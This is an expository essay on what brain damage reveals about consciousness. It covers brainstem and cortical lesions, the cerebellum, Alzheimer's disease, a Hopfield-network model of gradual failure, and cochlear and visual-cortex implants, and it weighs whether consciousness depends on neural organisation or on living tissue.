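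Damage to the visual cortex can also leave a blind patient insisting that they can see. This condition, Anton's syndrome, is rare and usually follows strokes on both sides of the brain. Patients describe the doctor's clothes wrongly, walk into furniture and blame the lighting. It is a form of anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own deficit. The areas that produce speech may no longer receive any signal that vision has failed, or the patient may have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight. In either case, a sincere report about one's own vision can be badly wrong, which will matter for thought experiments in which a person with an altered brain says that nothing has changed.

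### Small injuries that cause coma

Much smaller injuries than these can end consciousness completely if they are in the upper brainstem. The critical part is the tegmentum, which lies just behind the part of the pons (the brainstem's middle section) where damage causes locked-in syndrome. In experiments on cats in the 1930s and 1940s, cutting across the upper brainstem produced a lasting sleep-like state, and electrically stimulating the brainstem's core produced the brain waves of waking.

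Researchers made the first detailed maps in humans by overlaying the injuries of comatose patients to see where they coincided. In one such study, described by He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, Josef Parvizi and Antonio Damasio examined 47 patients with brainstem strokes and traced coma to the upper pontine tegmentum. This method can mislead, because if the blood supply makes strokes likely to damage a certain spot, many comatose patients will have damage there whether or not it causes coma.

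Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, dealt with this by comparing 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma with a control group of 24 that had not. They divided the brain into tiny cubes and tested whether damage to each one was more common in the patients with coma. They found one small area where it was, in the upper pontine tegmentum, towards the back and to one side.

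He and colleagues give the size of this area as 2 cubic millimetres, about 1/27,000 of the volume that a typical large stroke destroys. The comparison needs care because the 2 cubic millimetres are where the statistical link with coma was strongest, and the patients' injuries were larger. Lasting coma usually involves damage on both sides. Nobody has shown that destroying this area alone would make a person unconscious.

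To find what the site connects to, Fischer and colleagues then used scans of healthy people at rest to look for areas whose activity varies with that of the brainstem site. They found two areas in the cortex, one in the insula, which is folded deep in the side of the brain, and one towards the front of the midline. In patients with disorders of consciousness, the link between these two areas was weaker than normal, and more disrupted than other networks. This finding fits the idea that coma is a failure of a network that extends from the brainstem to the cortex, but it can't show that the weak link causes unconsciousness, since severe brain injury weakens many links.

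The evidence on the thalamus is more mixed. In some people, a single artery, the artery of Percheron, supplies the central thalamus on both sides, so a blockage there can damage both at once. Toker and Monti report that this often causes coma, apparently even when scans show no damage to the midbrain, just below. But in a study of thalamic strokes cited by He and colleagues, severe loss of arousal was associated with damage that extended into the midbrain or pons, and strokes confined to the thalamus had no significant effect on arousal. The two findings may be compatible, because scans can miss small midbrain injuries and most thalamic strokes affect only one side. Even if the central thalamus turns out to be critical, it and the brainstem together contain less than 1% of the brain's neurons.

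### Wounds to the cortex

If damage to one spot in the brainstem can cause coma, damage to a spot in the cortex might too. Snider, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, looked for such a spot in 171 American veterans who had survived penetrating head wounds in Vietnam. Their injuries were not strokes, but most of the damage was confined to the cortex and the fibres just under it. Medical records showed that 16 of the men had lost consciousness for more than a day, 91 for less than a day, and 64 not at all.

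The researchers traced each injury on a scan taken about 35 years later and tested every cube of tissue that was damaged in at least five men. No specific location predicted who had lost consciousness, but larger wounds and wounds on the left were more likely to cause unconsciousness. So the amount of tissue lost matters within the cortex, though it is a poor guide for comparing injuries to the cortex with injuries to the brainstem.

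The result for the left side may reflect how doctors judged consciousness. They counted a soldier as unconscious if he appeared so and did not respond to spoken commands. Damage to the left hemisphere often disrupts language, and someone who cannot understand a command may look less conscious than he is.

Snider and colleagues next tested whether the injuries had a network in common. Using scans of 1,000 healthy people, they measured how closely activity at the site of each man's injury normally varies with activity at the brainstem site that Fischer and colleagues found. They expressed this as a correlation, r, which is negative if activity at one site tends to rise as activity at the other falls. Injuries at sites with a more negative r were more likely to have caused loss of consciousness (p = 0.004). The link remained after the researchers adjusted for the size and side of the wound,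 and after they left out the 20 injuries that reached below the cortex.

They had not expected the correlation to be negative. They tentatively suggest that parts of the cortex normally restrain serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, and that damage to the cortex removes this restraint, letting the cells suppress activity across the whole brain. Experiments on rats give the idea some support, but nobody has tested it in patients.

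The study's evidence is weaker than its p-values alone would indicate. The correlations came from healthy strangers, not from the injured men. Bullets and shrapnel also raise the pressure in the skull and cause seizures, either of which can knock a person out wherever the wound is. Only men who survived for decades were scanned, so the sample excludes anyone whose injury permanently ended consciousness. Still, the study found no single critical location, which fits what doctors see in stroke patients, who can lose many different parts of the cortex and remain conscious.

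### The cerebellum

Damage to the cerebellum is the clearest evidence that consciousness does not depend on the number of living neurons. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, nearly sixty times as many as a typical large stroke destroys. A person with severe damage to it walks unsteadily, reaches clumsily and slurs their speech, and may have trouble planning or controlling their emotions. But they are awake and can describe what they see and feel.

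A few people are born without a cerebellum. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had gone to hospital with dizziness. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not walked on her own until she was seven, and she was still unsteady and slurred her speech slightly. She was married and had a daughter. Her brain had developed with only about a fifth of the usual number of neurons, yet she was clearly conscious.

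Two kinds of case can look like exceptions. A large bleed in the cerebellum may cause coma, but Egawa and colleagues note that it does so by pressing on the brainstem. Some patients, particularly children after surgery on the cerebellum, stop speaking for a time. Toker and Monti list this among the conditions that doctors can mistake for a disorder of consciousness.

Neurons in the cerebellum are as alive as any others. They burn sugar, maintain their membranes and release glutamate. The cerebellum differs from the cortex mainly in its wiring. The cortex is full of loops in which areas send signals back and forth over long distances, whereas the cerebellum consists largely of separate modules that work in parallel and pass signals mostly in one direction. Integrated information theory makes this difference central to its account of consciousness. Even without that theory, the cerebellum is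 evidence that the organisation of neural tissue matters more to consciousness than its quantity.

Biological naturalists who hold only that life is necessary for consciousness can accept that the cerebellum's 69 billion living neurons are unconscious. But they then concede that something besides life, most obviously the wiring, determines which living tissue is conscious. Someone could reply instead that cortical neurons have a biological property that cerebellar neurons lack. This is possible, since the cells differ in shape and in the mix of chemicals that act on them, but a defender of this view would have to say which property it is.

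### Recovery by rewiring

Dead neurons in the cortex do not grow back, yet many stroke patients improve for months. In the first days, swelling goes down and parts of the penumbra start working again. Later, surviving neurons form new connections and strengthen old ones, and some areas take on new functions.

In a 1996 study, Randolph Nudo and colleagues destroyed a small part of the cortex that controlled one hand in monkeys, then trained the animals to pick food pellets out of small wells. As the monkeys regained their skill, control of the hand in some of them spread into neighbouring cortex that had previously moved the elbow and shoulder. Young human brains can reorganise on a larger scale. In 2022, Elissa Newport and colleagues described teenagers and young adults who used language normally despite a large left-hemisphere stroke around the time of birth. Their brain activity for language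 was in the right hemisphere, in roughly the mirror image of its usual locations in the left.

These are recoveries of skill, and blindsight seems to show that a skill can return without any experience. Better evidence about consciousness comes from a boy in Australia who lost most of the primary visual cortex on both sides when he was about nine days old. An adult with that injury would be blind. By the age of seven he used his sight in everyday life and could name colours, recognise faces and find his way around. Another route from the eyes to the cortex had apparently taken over.

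Something similar may happen with arousal. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, researchers put animals in a coma by cutting off the blood supply to part of the brainstem. As the animals came round, scans showed stronger connectivity between the arousal centres and several structures above them. This increase appeared very early in recovery, which suggests that existing pathways had changed how they worked before new fibres could grow.

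In the language of roles and realisers, a role has passed from one set of cells to another. No particular neuron is essential to seeing or speaking if other neurons can do its job, as a defender of organisation would predict. But the replacements are also living neurons, from the same brain and with much the same chemistry, so recovery after a stroke leaves open whether anything other than a neuron could do the job.

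### Wiring or chemistry

Stroke changes both tissue and organisation, so it belongs in the bottom right of the two-by-two table. Comparing patients is still slightly informative, because it rules out the crude view that consciousness depends simply on the quantity of living brain. The location of the lost neurons in the network matters far more. A coma from a brainstem stroke is especially strong evidence of this, since nearly all the cortex may still be alive, with its blood supply and internal connections. Defenders of organisation can explain that case, because Chalmers's principle requires matching states as well as matching wiring, and a cortex without its normal input from below is in a very different state. According to *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, such a cortex falls into sleep-like slow waves, much as the isolated cortex did after hemispherotomy.

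The brainstem does more than pass on signals. Several small clusters of its cells send long, branching fibres across the brain and release chemicals that change how other neurons respond. One cluster supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline, and others supply serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine. Someone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue can argue that a brainstem stroke causes coma because it deprives the cortex of these chemicals. The same argument could explain why damage to the cerebellum generally spares consciousness, if the cerebellum's chemistry matters less to experience.

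He and colleagues review experiments on which of these chemicals keep an animal awake. Researchers woke unconscious mice by using light to activate their dopamine cells. Drugs that block dopamine's receptors abolished the effect, so dopamine itself caused the waking. The results for serotonin conflict. Activating cells that release acetylcholine had little effect on waking, but activating neighbouring cells that release glutamate clearly woke the animals. Neurons everywhere use glutamate for fast, ordinary signalling, so at least part of what the brainstem supplies looks like the kind of input a switching network would need.

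The slower chemicals could also count as part of the network. In the textbook model of a neuron, a chemical that makes neurons fire more easily acts, roughly, by lowering the threshold θ across a large area. A defender of organisation can include this in the description by treating the brainstem cells as components and the threshold as part of each neuron's state. They would then expect any other means of lowering the threshold to work as well. A defender of tissue would expect consciousness to depend on the chemical itself. Testing this would require restoring the brainstem's influence on the firing of the cortex without restoring its chemicals, and a stroke can't provide that test because it removes both together.

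## Alzheimer's disease: slow loss of neurons and synapses

Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, kills neurons over many years, whereas a large stroke kills them within hours. Neurons often lose synapses well before they die, so for a time a patient has much living cortex with fewer and fewer connections. This seems to offer a chance to see whether experience depends on the cells or on their connections. The disease is also slow enough for patients to describe, at least early on, what is happening to them.

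### What dies first

In Alzheimer's disease, the protein fragment amyloid-beta clumps into plaques between neurons, and the protein tau forms tangles inside them. Warren (2021), in *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias*, puts the start of the disease about 20 years before the first symptoms. The damage typically begins in the entorhinal cortex, a small area on the inner side of the temporal lobe. It spreads to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events, then to the rear of the temporal and parietal lobes, and eventually to most of the cortex. The areas that first receive signals from the eyes, ears and skin are usually spared until late in the disease.

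The best-known estimates of this neuron loss come from a 1996 study by Teresa Gómez-Isla and colleagues, who examined the entorhinal cortex of 20 people after death. Some had been cognitively healthy and others had had dementia, from very mild to severe. Counting neurons per slice can mislead, because the remaining cells sit closer together as the brain shrinks. The researchers therefore used stereology, which estimates the total number of cells in a region from small samples spaced evenly through its volume.

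Healthy people had about 7 million neurons in the region, and no fewer at 90 than at 60. People with very mild dementia had 32% fewer. Losses were much greater in layers II and IV than in the rest. Layer II supplies most of the excitatory input to the hippocampus, and layer IV receives much of what the hippocampus sends back. The table applies the percentage losses to the healthy counts.

| | Healthy | Very mild dementia | Severe dementia |
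|---|---|---|---|
| Layer II | 650,000 | 260,000 (60% lost) | 65,000 (90% lost) |
| Layer IV | 1 million | 600,000 (40% lost) | 300,000 (70% lost) |

A loss of 32% is about 2.2 million neurons, about as many as an average large stroke destroys in just over a minute. Losing these neurons matters so much because of their location. The hippocampus may still have most of its own neurons, but the disease has cut many of its connections to the rest of the cortex.

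Losing synapses seems to matter even more than losing cell bodies. In 1991 Robert Terry and colleagues compared 15 patients with nine people with healthy brains. They estimated synapse density by staining samples of cortex for a protein found at synapses and measuring how dark the stain was. Synapse density correlated very strongly with scores on three tests of mental ability, whereas plaques and tangles correlated only weakly. A formula that combined synapse density in two areas with plaque density in one gave a correlation of 0.96 with scores on a dementia scale. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the measures that fit best in a small sample. Larger autopsy studies have since found that tangles also track decline fairly well, but the weak link with plaques has held up better. The antibody lecanemab clears amyloid from the brain, but patients who took it in its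 main trial still declined, only about 27% more slowly over 18 months than those on placebo.

Researchers can now estimate synapse density in living people. They inject a radioactive tracer that binds to SV2A, a protein in the small sacs that hold a neuron's transmitters, and measure the binding with a PET scanner. In 2018 Ming-Kai Chen and colleagues found about 40% less binding in the hippocampus of ten patients, most of them mildly affected, than in 11 healthy people. Adam Mecca and colleagues later found less binding across much of the cortex, and in a 2022 study of 45 patients, those with less binding overall did worse on cognitive tests. Researchers cannot tell from these scans whether a brain has fewer synapses or less SV2A in each synapse.

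This is good evidence that mental ability depends on connections, but it doesn't neatly separate the loss of wiring from the loss of tissue. A synapse is living tissue, so losing one removes both a connection and a patch of membrane with its chemistry. The surviving neurons are also unhealthy. Many contain tangles, and scans show that the affected areas use less sugar than normal.

### What patients stop experiencing

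In *Understanding Alzheimer's disease as a disorder of consciousness*, Huntley, Fleming and colleagues (2021) describe a rough order in which patients lose awareness. Complex forms tend to go first and simple sensation last, though patients differ greatly.

One early change is anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own impairment, which affects up to 80% of patients. A woman who can no longer manage her money may insist that she can. This could happen in at least two ways. She may fail to notice her mistakes as she makes them, or notice them but form no lasting memory of them, so that her picture of herself stops updating. Some researchers call the result a "petrified self", because the patient relies on an old description. Patients who deny a problem sometimes adjust their behaviour as if they knew about it, so some knowledge of the problem may survive in another form.

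Anosognosia impairs self-knowledge without removing consciousness. The woman still sees the bank statement and may feel annoyed when her daughter takes it away. Her case is evidence against any theory on which experience requires an accurate view of one's own mind.

Another early loss, closer to experience itself, is the ability to relive past events. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished this ability from knowing that an event happened. Someone may know that they married in June yet be unable to relive any of the day. Huntley and colleagues report that reliving is already impaired in mild to moderate disease, when knowledge of facts can be better preserved. Patients also find it harder to imagine scenes and to tell what they imagined from what really happened, which may contribute to delusions such as the belief that an impostor has replaced a carer.

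Memory can also work without any experience of remembering. In a test that Warren describes, patients read a list of words that includes "defend". Later, when asked for the first word they can think of that begins with "def", they tend to say "defend", although they do not recall seeing a list. As with blindsight, the information still affects behaviour after the person has lost the experience that normally accompanies it.

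Basic sensation lasts longest. Patients with mild or moderate disease can say what they see and feel, and there is little doubt that they have these experiences. Patients with severe disease speak unreliably or not at all, so researchers observe their faces, posture and bodily responses such as heart rate. A review that Huntley and colleagues cite found eight studies suggesting that these patients still respond to pleasant and unpleasant stimuli, including touch and music. A response does not prove experience, since D.B. could respond to lights he said he did not see. But when a patient smiles at a familiar song, experience is the more likely explanation, partly because the sensory areas of the cortex are among the last to degenerate.

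Neurologists disagree on whether to call this a disorder of consciousness. Huntley and colleagues do, because they count self-awareness and reflection as parts of consciousness. Friedman, Turk and Budson (2023), in *The Current of Consciousness*, say that dementia is not generally a disorder of the level of consciousness (wakefulness) but almost always changes what people experience. For example, patients with Alzheimer's disease rate their mental images of sights and sounds as poor.

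Friedman and colleagues also use dementia to argue against theories that place consciousness in one part of the cortex. If consciousness depended on the frontal lobes, they argue, people with moderate frontotemporal dementia, which damages those lobes, should become unconscious. If it depended on the back of the brain, so should people with posterior cortical atrophy, a form of dementia that mainly destroys visual and spatial abilities. People with these conditions remain conscious. The argument has some force, but the degeneration is partial, so a region could be necessary for consciousness and still function well enough after damage to support it. Friedman and colleagues prefer the theory that conscious experience is itself a kind of memory, so they also have to explain why Alzheimer's patients remain conscious after losing so much memory. Their explanation is that different aspects of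 experience depend on different areas of cortex, each of which can fail separately.

### Do patients end in a vegetative state?

A person in a vegetative state is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. Huntley and colleagues say that people with severe dementia very rarely meet the criteria for this state, and cite a 1997 paper by Ladislav Volicer and colleagues whose title asks whether it exists in Alzheimer's disease. But Toker and Monti cite a study in which 35.2% of dementia patients in long-term care met the criteria. The two claims cannot both be right if they describe the same population.

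The study that Toker and Monti cite covered a much narrower group than "dementia patients in long-term care" suggests. Jaul and Calderon-Margalit (2007), in *Persistent vegetative state and dementia in the elderly*, followed all 88 patients admitted to one skilled nursing department in Jerusalem over 17 months. Such departments take people who are already severely disabled. According to the abstract, 30.5% of the patients were vegetative as measured by a disability scale, but the abstract also refers to 31 vegetative patients, which would be 35.2% of 88. Doctors had diagnosed only 15% as vegetative on admission. Jaul and Calderon-Margalit interpret the gap as evidence that hospital staff overlook the condition, but it could also mean that the scale overdiagnoses it.

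The Disability Rating Scale may misclassify people with late-stage dementia as vegetative. It was designed for people with severe head injuries and runs from 0 to 29, with a score of 22 or more counting as vegetative. Of the 29 points, 17 measure dependence, based on whether patients know how to eat, use the toilet and groom themselves, how much help they need, and whether they could work. Someone in the last stage of dementia is likely to get all 17, whatever they are experiencing. If they are also mute (4 points) and can push a painful stimulus away but not obey an instruction (1 point), they reach 22. On the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, the usual test for disorders of consciousness, the same purposeful movement towards the source of pain would be a sign of minimal consciousness.

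The two claims about how common the vegetative state is can therefore both be roughly right. If one dementia patient in fifty were disabled enough for a department like the one in Jerusalem, and 35% of those were vegetative, only 0.7% of all dementia patients would be vegetative.

People who meet the criteria may still be aware. Toker and Monti point out that late dementia takes away language, skilled movement and the ability to recognise objects, and even the better scales rely on these abilities. A patient might hear a request to pick up a cup but understand neither the words nor what the cup is for. Toker and Monti suggest that this may explain a puzzling report from 1985, in which the overall shrinkage of the cortex did not distinguish dementia patients diagnosed as vegetative from the rest. The diagnosis may have depended partly on whether patients still had the abilities needed for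 the test.

In 2021, Huntley and colleagues proposed tests that need no cooperation from the patient. In one, a magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex through the skull, and an EEG records the response. The complexity of that response distinguishes waking from deep sleep and anaesthesia, and the test would work in someone who cannot understand speech. At the time, nobody knew what range of values people with severe Alzheimer's disease would show.

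### Brief returns of ability

Relatives and nurses sometimes report that a person with advanced dementia, after months without speaking sensibly, suddenly recognises the family, talks about the past and asks after someone by name. These episodes, which researchers call paradoxical lucidity, may last minutes or hours, and in many accounts the patient dies soon afterwards. Warren takes them as a challenge to the assumption that the losses in dementia are irreversible.

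The evidence is weak so far. The largest collection, which Alexander Batthyány and Bruce Greyson published in 2021, contains witnesses' reports of episodes of lucidity in 124 patients. In more than 80% of the cases, the witness described a full return of memory, orientation and conversation. That figure covers only the episodes people chose to report, so it doesn't show how often they happen. Witnesses are more likely to remember and report a striking conversation than a slightly better afternoon, and a grieving relative may read more into a few words than a stranger would. Nobody tested the patients' memory before, during and after the episodes. Some patients may also have been recovering from delirium, a temporary confusion that infections and drugs often cause in people with dementia. Later projects have tried to record episodes as they occur, in some cases on video, which would resolve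 several of these doubts.

If even a few of the accounts are accurate, part of the disability would come from cells that are working badly rather than missing. Dead cortical neurons do not grow back in an afternoon, and the brain cannot rebuild the particular pattern of connections that held a daughter's name. So whatever the patient needed to recognise her must still have been there the day before, in a form the brain could not use.

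There is better evidence that this can happen in other settings. Toker and Monti mention rare episodes in Parkinson's disease in which a patient becomes unresponsive for minutes to more than a day and then recovers completely, which suggests that circuits can fail temporarily while remaining intact. In 2016 Dheeraj Roy and colleagues gave a shock in a particular box to mice bred to develop features of early Alzheimer's disease. The mice showed no fear when returned to the box a day later, but they froze when the researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during the shock. The memory was still stored, but being in the box no longer brought it back. These mice were at an early stage of the disease, and the result does not show that the same is true of a person near death.

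Either view can explain a brief return. A defender of organisation would say that the network's connections survived and its activity had gone wrong for a time, while a biological naturalist would say that sick cells briefly recovered.

### Gradual failure in a simple network

Patients can lose many neurons before anyone notices a problem, and it may seem that only something as adaptable as living tissue could absorb such damage. A network of simple switches does it too. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described one that stores memories in its connections. Its units are like McCulloch and Pitts's, but with states of +1 and −1 and a threshold of zero. A memory is a pattern of states across all N units. To store p patterns, one sets the weight between any two units i and j to

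wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × (the sum, over the p patterns, of xᵢxⱼ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the states of the two units in each pattern. Units that usually agree then push each other towards the same state, and units that usually differ push each other apart. If the network starts with part of a stored pattern, it tends to fill in the rest.

To see how reliable this is, put the network in one of its stored patterns and look at the input to a single unit. Each of the other units pushes it towards its correct state with a strength of 1/N, which adds up to about 1. This is the signal. The other p − 1 patterns contribute about N(p − 1) further pushes of the same size in random directions. Random pushes mostly cancel, and what remains is typically about √(N(p − 1))/N, or √((p − 1)/N). This is the noise. Dividing one by the other gives

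signal ÷ noise ≈ √(N/(p − 1))

A unit takes the wrong state if the noise opposes the signal and is larger than it. When the patterns are random, the noise roughly follows a bell curve, so the chance of an error is the area in one tail beyond the size of the signal, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If some units die and the rest keep their old weights, the signal and the noise both shrink, and the same formula holds with N as the number of survivors. With five stored patterns, p − 1 is 4.

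| Surviving units | Signal ÷ noise | Chance that a given unit is wrong | Chance that any unit in the pattern is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 35,000 |
| 80 | 4.5 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1 in 79 (1.3%) | about 23% |

The network's memory fails gradually as it loses units. Losing the first 20 makes errors about 13 times as likely, but they are still so rare that nobody using the network would notice. With 80 units gone, nearly a quarter of recalls contain a mistake, and one wrong unit can cause errors in others.

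Cutting connections has much the same effect as removing units. If all 100 units survive but each keeps only 20 randomly chosen inputs, the ratio is again about 2.2. About 72% of recalls contain an error, because there are now 100 units that could be wrong. This agrees with Terry's finding that a brain can have many living neurons and still do badly if it has lost synapses.

The network can also produce something like paradoxical lucidity. Suppose a random disturbance is added to every unit's input in the network with 80 surviving units, and its typical size is half that of the signal remaining after the loss. The ratio falls from 4.5 to about 1.8, and on average nearly three units are wrong at each recall. When the disturbance stops, recall is immediately almost perfect again, because the disturbance didn't change the weights.

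The model shows that switches alone can produce a long period of hidden damage followed by obvious failure, so the same course in a patient is not evidence of anything special about living cells. Because it models memory, not experience, it gives no reason to think that a hundred switches feel anything when they recall a pattern, or that a patient's experience fades for the same reason as their memory. It also removes units at random, whereas the disease begins in a few critical layers, and a real brain can partly compensate as the damage occurs.

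### A man with a very thin cortex

In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a 44-year-old French civil servant who had gone to hospital because his left leg was slightly weak. Scans showed that fluid filled most of his skull and that his brain had become a thin layer around it. Doctors had fitted a drain when he was six months old to treat hydrocephalus, a build-up of this fluid. He was married with two children. His IQ was 75, a score that about 95% of people exceed, but he was plainly conscious and lived an ordinary life.

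The doctors reported how his brain looked on a scan but did not count his neurons. His thin cortex could have contained far more neurons than its size suggests, because fluid that builds up slowly can stretch and compress tissue without killing all the cells in it, and some of the missing volume may have been nerve fibres and their insulation. The scan therefore does not establish that he had lost 90% of his brain, as popular accounts often say, or that neurons hardly matter, as some conclude.

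Brain volume can be a misleading measure of neuron loss in other diseases too. Toker and Monti describe a patient with anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, in which antibodies attack receptors on neurons. Parts of the patient's brain visibly shrank during a long period of unresponsiveness, yet the patient recovered almost completely over five years. This recovery would be very hard to explain if shrinkage always meant that neurons had died.

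A person with moderate Alzheimer's disease usually has much more brain tissue visible on a scan than Feuillet's patient did, but can do much less. The most likely reason is that the patient's brain had grown around the fluid from infancy and kept the connections it needed, whereas Alzheimer's disease destroys connections that an adult already relies on. But we have no count of his neurons or synapses, so his case supports this explanation only weakly.

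### What neural loss can and cannot tell us

It is tempting to argue that because the mind fails as the network fails, the mind must be nothing more than the network. A biological naturalist could argue just as easily that because the mind fails as living tissue dies, the mind must depend on life. To see why neither argument works, we can ask how probable the decline is on each view. The rule for updating beliefs is

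new odds = old odds × (probability of the decline if only organisation matters ÷ probability of the decline if living tissue is needed too)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Both views predict the decline, because the disease destroys tissue and organisation together. If we give the decline a probability of 0.95 on both views, the ratio is 1 and we should keep the odds we started with. Even if one view predicted the decline slightly better, say 0.99 against 0.90, the ratio would be 1.1, which would raise a 50% belief in that view only to about 52%.

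Studying more people with Alzheimer's disease does little to show whether consciousness needs living tissue or only the organisation of a switching network. Tens of millions of people have the disease, but they share the same biology, so once we have seen a few decline, both views predict that the next one will too. The same argument applies to stroke.

The disease does count against views that make the decline surprising, such as the view that the mind doesn't depend on the brain at all. Somebody who held that view without knowing about dementia would have no reason to expect that losing cells in the entorhinal cortex would stop a person from reliving their wedding. If we give the decline a probability of 0.1 on that view and 0.95 on the view that the mind does depend on the brain, it is 9.5 times as likely on the second view, which is enough to raise a 50% belief in dependence to about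 90%. A defender might answer that the brain is like a radio, which distorts the programme when it breaks but does not create it. That makes the decline less surprising, but only by adding that the mind needs an intact brain for memory, imagination and judgement, which leaves little for the independent part to do.

Alzheimer's disease also counts, though less decisively, against the view that living neurons are sufficient for a person's normal experience. Patients lose the ability to relive their past while many of the neurons involved are still alive but poorly connected. Progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a viral disease that destroys the insulation around nerve fibres, provides a sharper example. Toker and Monti describe two patients who ended in a vegetative state although the structure of the cortex had survived, and they conclude that disconnection was probably the cause. If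 those patients really had lost awareness, their cases suggest, as does the isolated cortex after hemispherotomy, that living cortex is not sufficient for consciousness.

None of this bears on whether consciousness needs living tissue. Challenging that claim would require a non-living replacement to take over the work of the missing cells, and no disease provides one.

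## Implants that do some of the work of lost neurons

Surgeons have begun to replace neurons with machinery. More than a million people have received a cochlear implant, which does the work of dead sensory cells in the inner ear. A much smaller number of blind people have had electrodes implanted in the visual cortex, and some people with epilepsy have tried a device that imitates part of the hippocampus. These are the closest real cases to changing the brain's material while keeping its organisation, but in all of them a lot of living tissue still has to respond before the person experiences anything.

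### Hearing through electrodes

Sound normally reaches the brain through hair cells in the cochlea, the spiral tube of the inner ear. Hair cells turn vibration into chemical signals that make the neurons of the spiral ganglion fire, and the fibres of these neurons form the auditory nerve. In many deaf people the hair cells have died but enough neurons survive for an implant to stimulate them directly. A processor worn on the head divides sound into frequency bands, measures the energy in each, and sends pulses of corresponding strength to a string of 12 to 22 electrodes inside the cochlea. The deeper an electrode sits, the lower the notes carried by the neurons it excites.

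A cochlear implant bypasses only the hair cells, which are sensory cells, not neurons. Everything from the spiral ganglion to the cortex is still living tissue and functions as usual.

*Ten years of research on the sound quality of cochlear implants* (Dorman, Natale and Stohl, 2026) describes a survey of 255 users in Hanover. Many recalled that speech had at first sounded computer-like, metallic or like Mickey Mouse. About 20% said it had been clear then, and 66% said it was clear now, after years of use. They judged the early sound from memory, so the real improvement may have been smaller or larger. Only about a third called the sound clear without also choosing a word that described distortion.

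People who are deaf in one ear can make a better comparison. Researchers play clean speech to the implant and altered speech to the good ear, then adjust the altered speech until the two sound alike. The first patient Dorman's group tested said her implant sounded like someone talking from behind a door. The usual simulations of an implant, which rebuild speech from bands of noise or pure tones, matched poorly. *A digital audio workstation approach for matching the sound quality of speech* reports average scores of 1.7 out of 10 for noise bands and 2.9 for tones. Altered natural speech did much better, and in *Close approximations to the sound of a cochlear implant* (Dorman, Natale and colleagues, 2024), ten patients rated their matches between 9.5 and 10. But only about a third of patients manage a close match, and one of the researchers works for the company that made those ten implants.

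These matches are good evidence because one person hears both sounds and compares them directly. For some users, an artificial signal produces nearly the same experience as ordinary, slightly muffled speech, so hearing does not seem to need living hair cells. A biological naturalist can accept this, since hair cells only supply the brain with input. An auditory brainstem implant also bypasses the spiral ganglion and the auditory nerve, by stimulating the cochlear nucleus. Its users hear sounds too, though most understand speech less well than cochlear implant users do.

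### Points of light in the visual cortex

Retinal implants do for the eye roughly what cochlear implants do for the ear. Users of two early models described seeing "flickering lights" or "Eiffel Tower lights", according to *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology*. Newer ones work better. In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported that, a year after receiving a 378-pixel chip, 26 of 32 people could read noticeably smaller letters than before.

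An implant in the visual cortex bypasses far more, including the eye, the optic nerve and the visual part of the thalamus. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. For six months she had an array of 96 needle electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, near the border between the primary visual cortex and the next visual area.

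Current through 88 of the electrodes made her see phosphenes, spots of light that appear without any light causing them. Most looked like white pinpoints at arm's length, though very weak currents produced only a dim change that she found hard to locate. She also saw spontaneous phosphenes, so the researchers tested whether she could distinguish them from those caused by the current. They gave her 1,000 real stimuli and 500 sham ones, each with the same tone. She reported a phosphene for 947 of the real stimuli and 23 of the shams, which rules out guessing.

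Phosphenes often merge instead of staying separate like pixels on a screen. When the researchers stimulated two electrodes at once, she saw two separate spots only 24% of the time, and one larger spot otherwise. With training she could still recognise some letters, including I, L, C, V and O, as *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports. Another group had more success stimulating points on the cortex in sequence to draw a letter. Live Science's *Blind people could 'see' letters that scientists drew on their brains* describes their tests in three sighted and two blind people.

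The array has far fewer electrodes than there are neurons beneath it. The cortex's 16 billion neurons are spread over roughly 200,000 square millimetres, or about 80,000 per square millimetre. An array 4 millimetres on a side therefore covers about 1.3 million neurons, or more than 13,000 per electrode. Later devices have more electrodes. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* describes two men in Chicago who received 400 and 512. But simulations by Fine and Boynton (2024) in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* indicate that the organisation of the visual cortex will probably limit what users see for the foreseeable future. Beyeler (2025), in *Bionic Vision as Neuroadaptive XR*, argues that higher resolution alone will not make the experience natural. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has promised sight even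 to people born blind, but Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that no patient has received its visual implant.

Fernández's array could also record from nearby neurons, and the recordings show how much the living cortex contributes. In one test, the researchers sent the same current through one electrode ten times. Each stimulation increased the firing of nearby neurons, but the woman saw a light only on the last four. She reported seeing something in about 75% of all the trials in which stimulation increased local firing. So extra firing near the electrode was not enough for her to see a light, which probably also depended on the state of the rest of her visual system.

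Two newer studies measured this relationship more closely. Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time are implanted* (2025) describes work in which Fabrizio Grani and colleagues tested two more blind people. Neurons near the electrodes were more active when the participants reported a phosphene, and in one participant this activity also varied with how bright the phosphene looked. Two bursts of stimulation had to be about 300 milliseconds apart to produce separate flashes.

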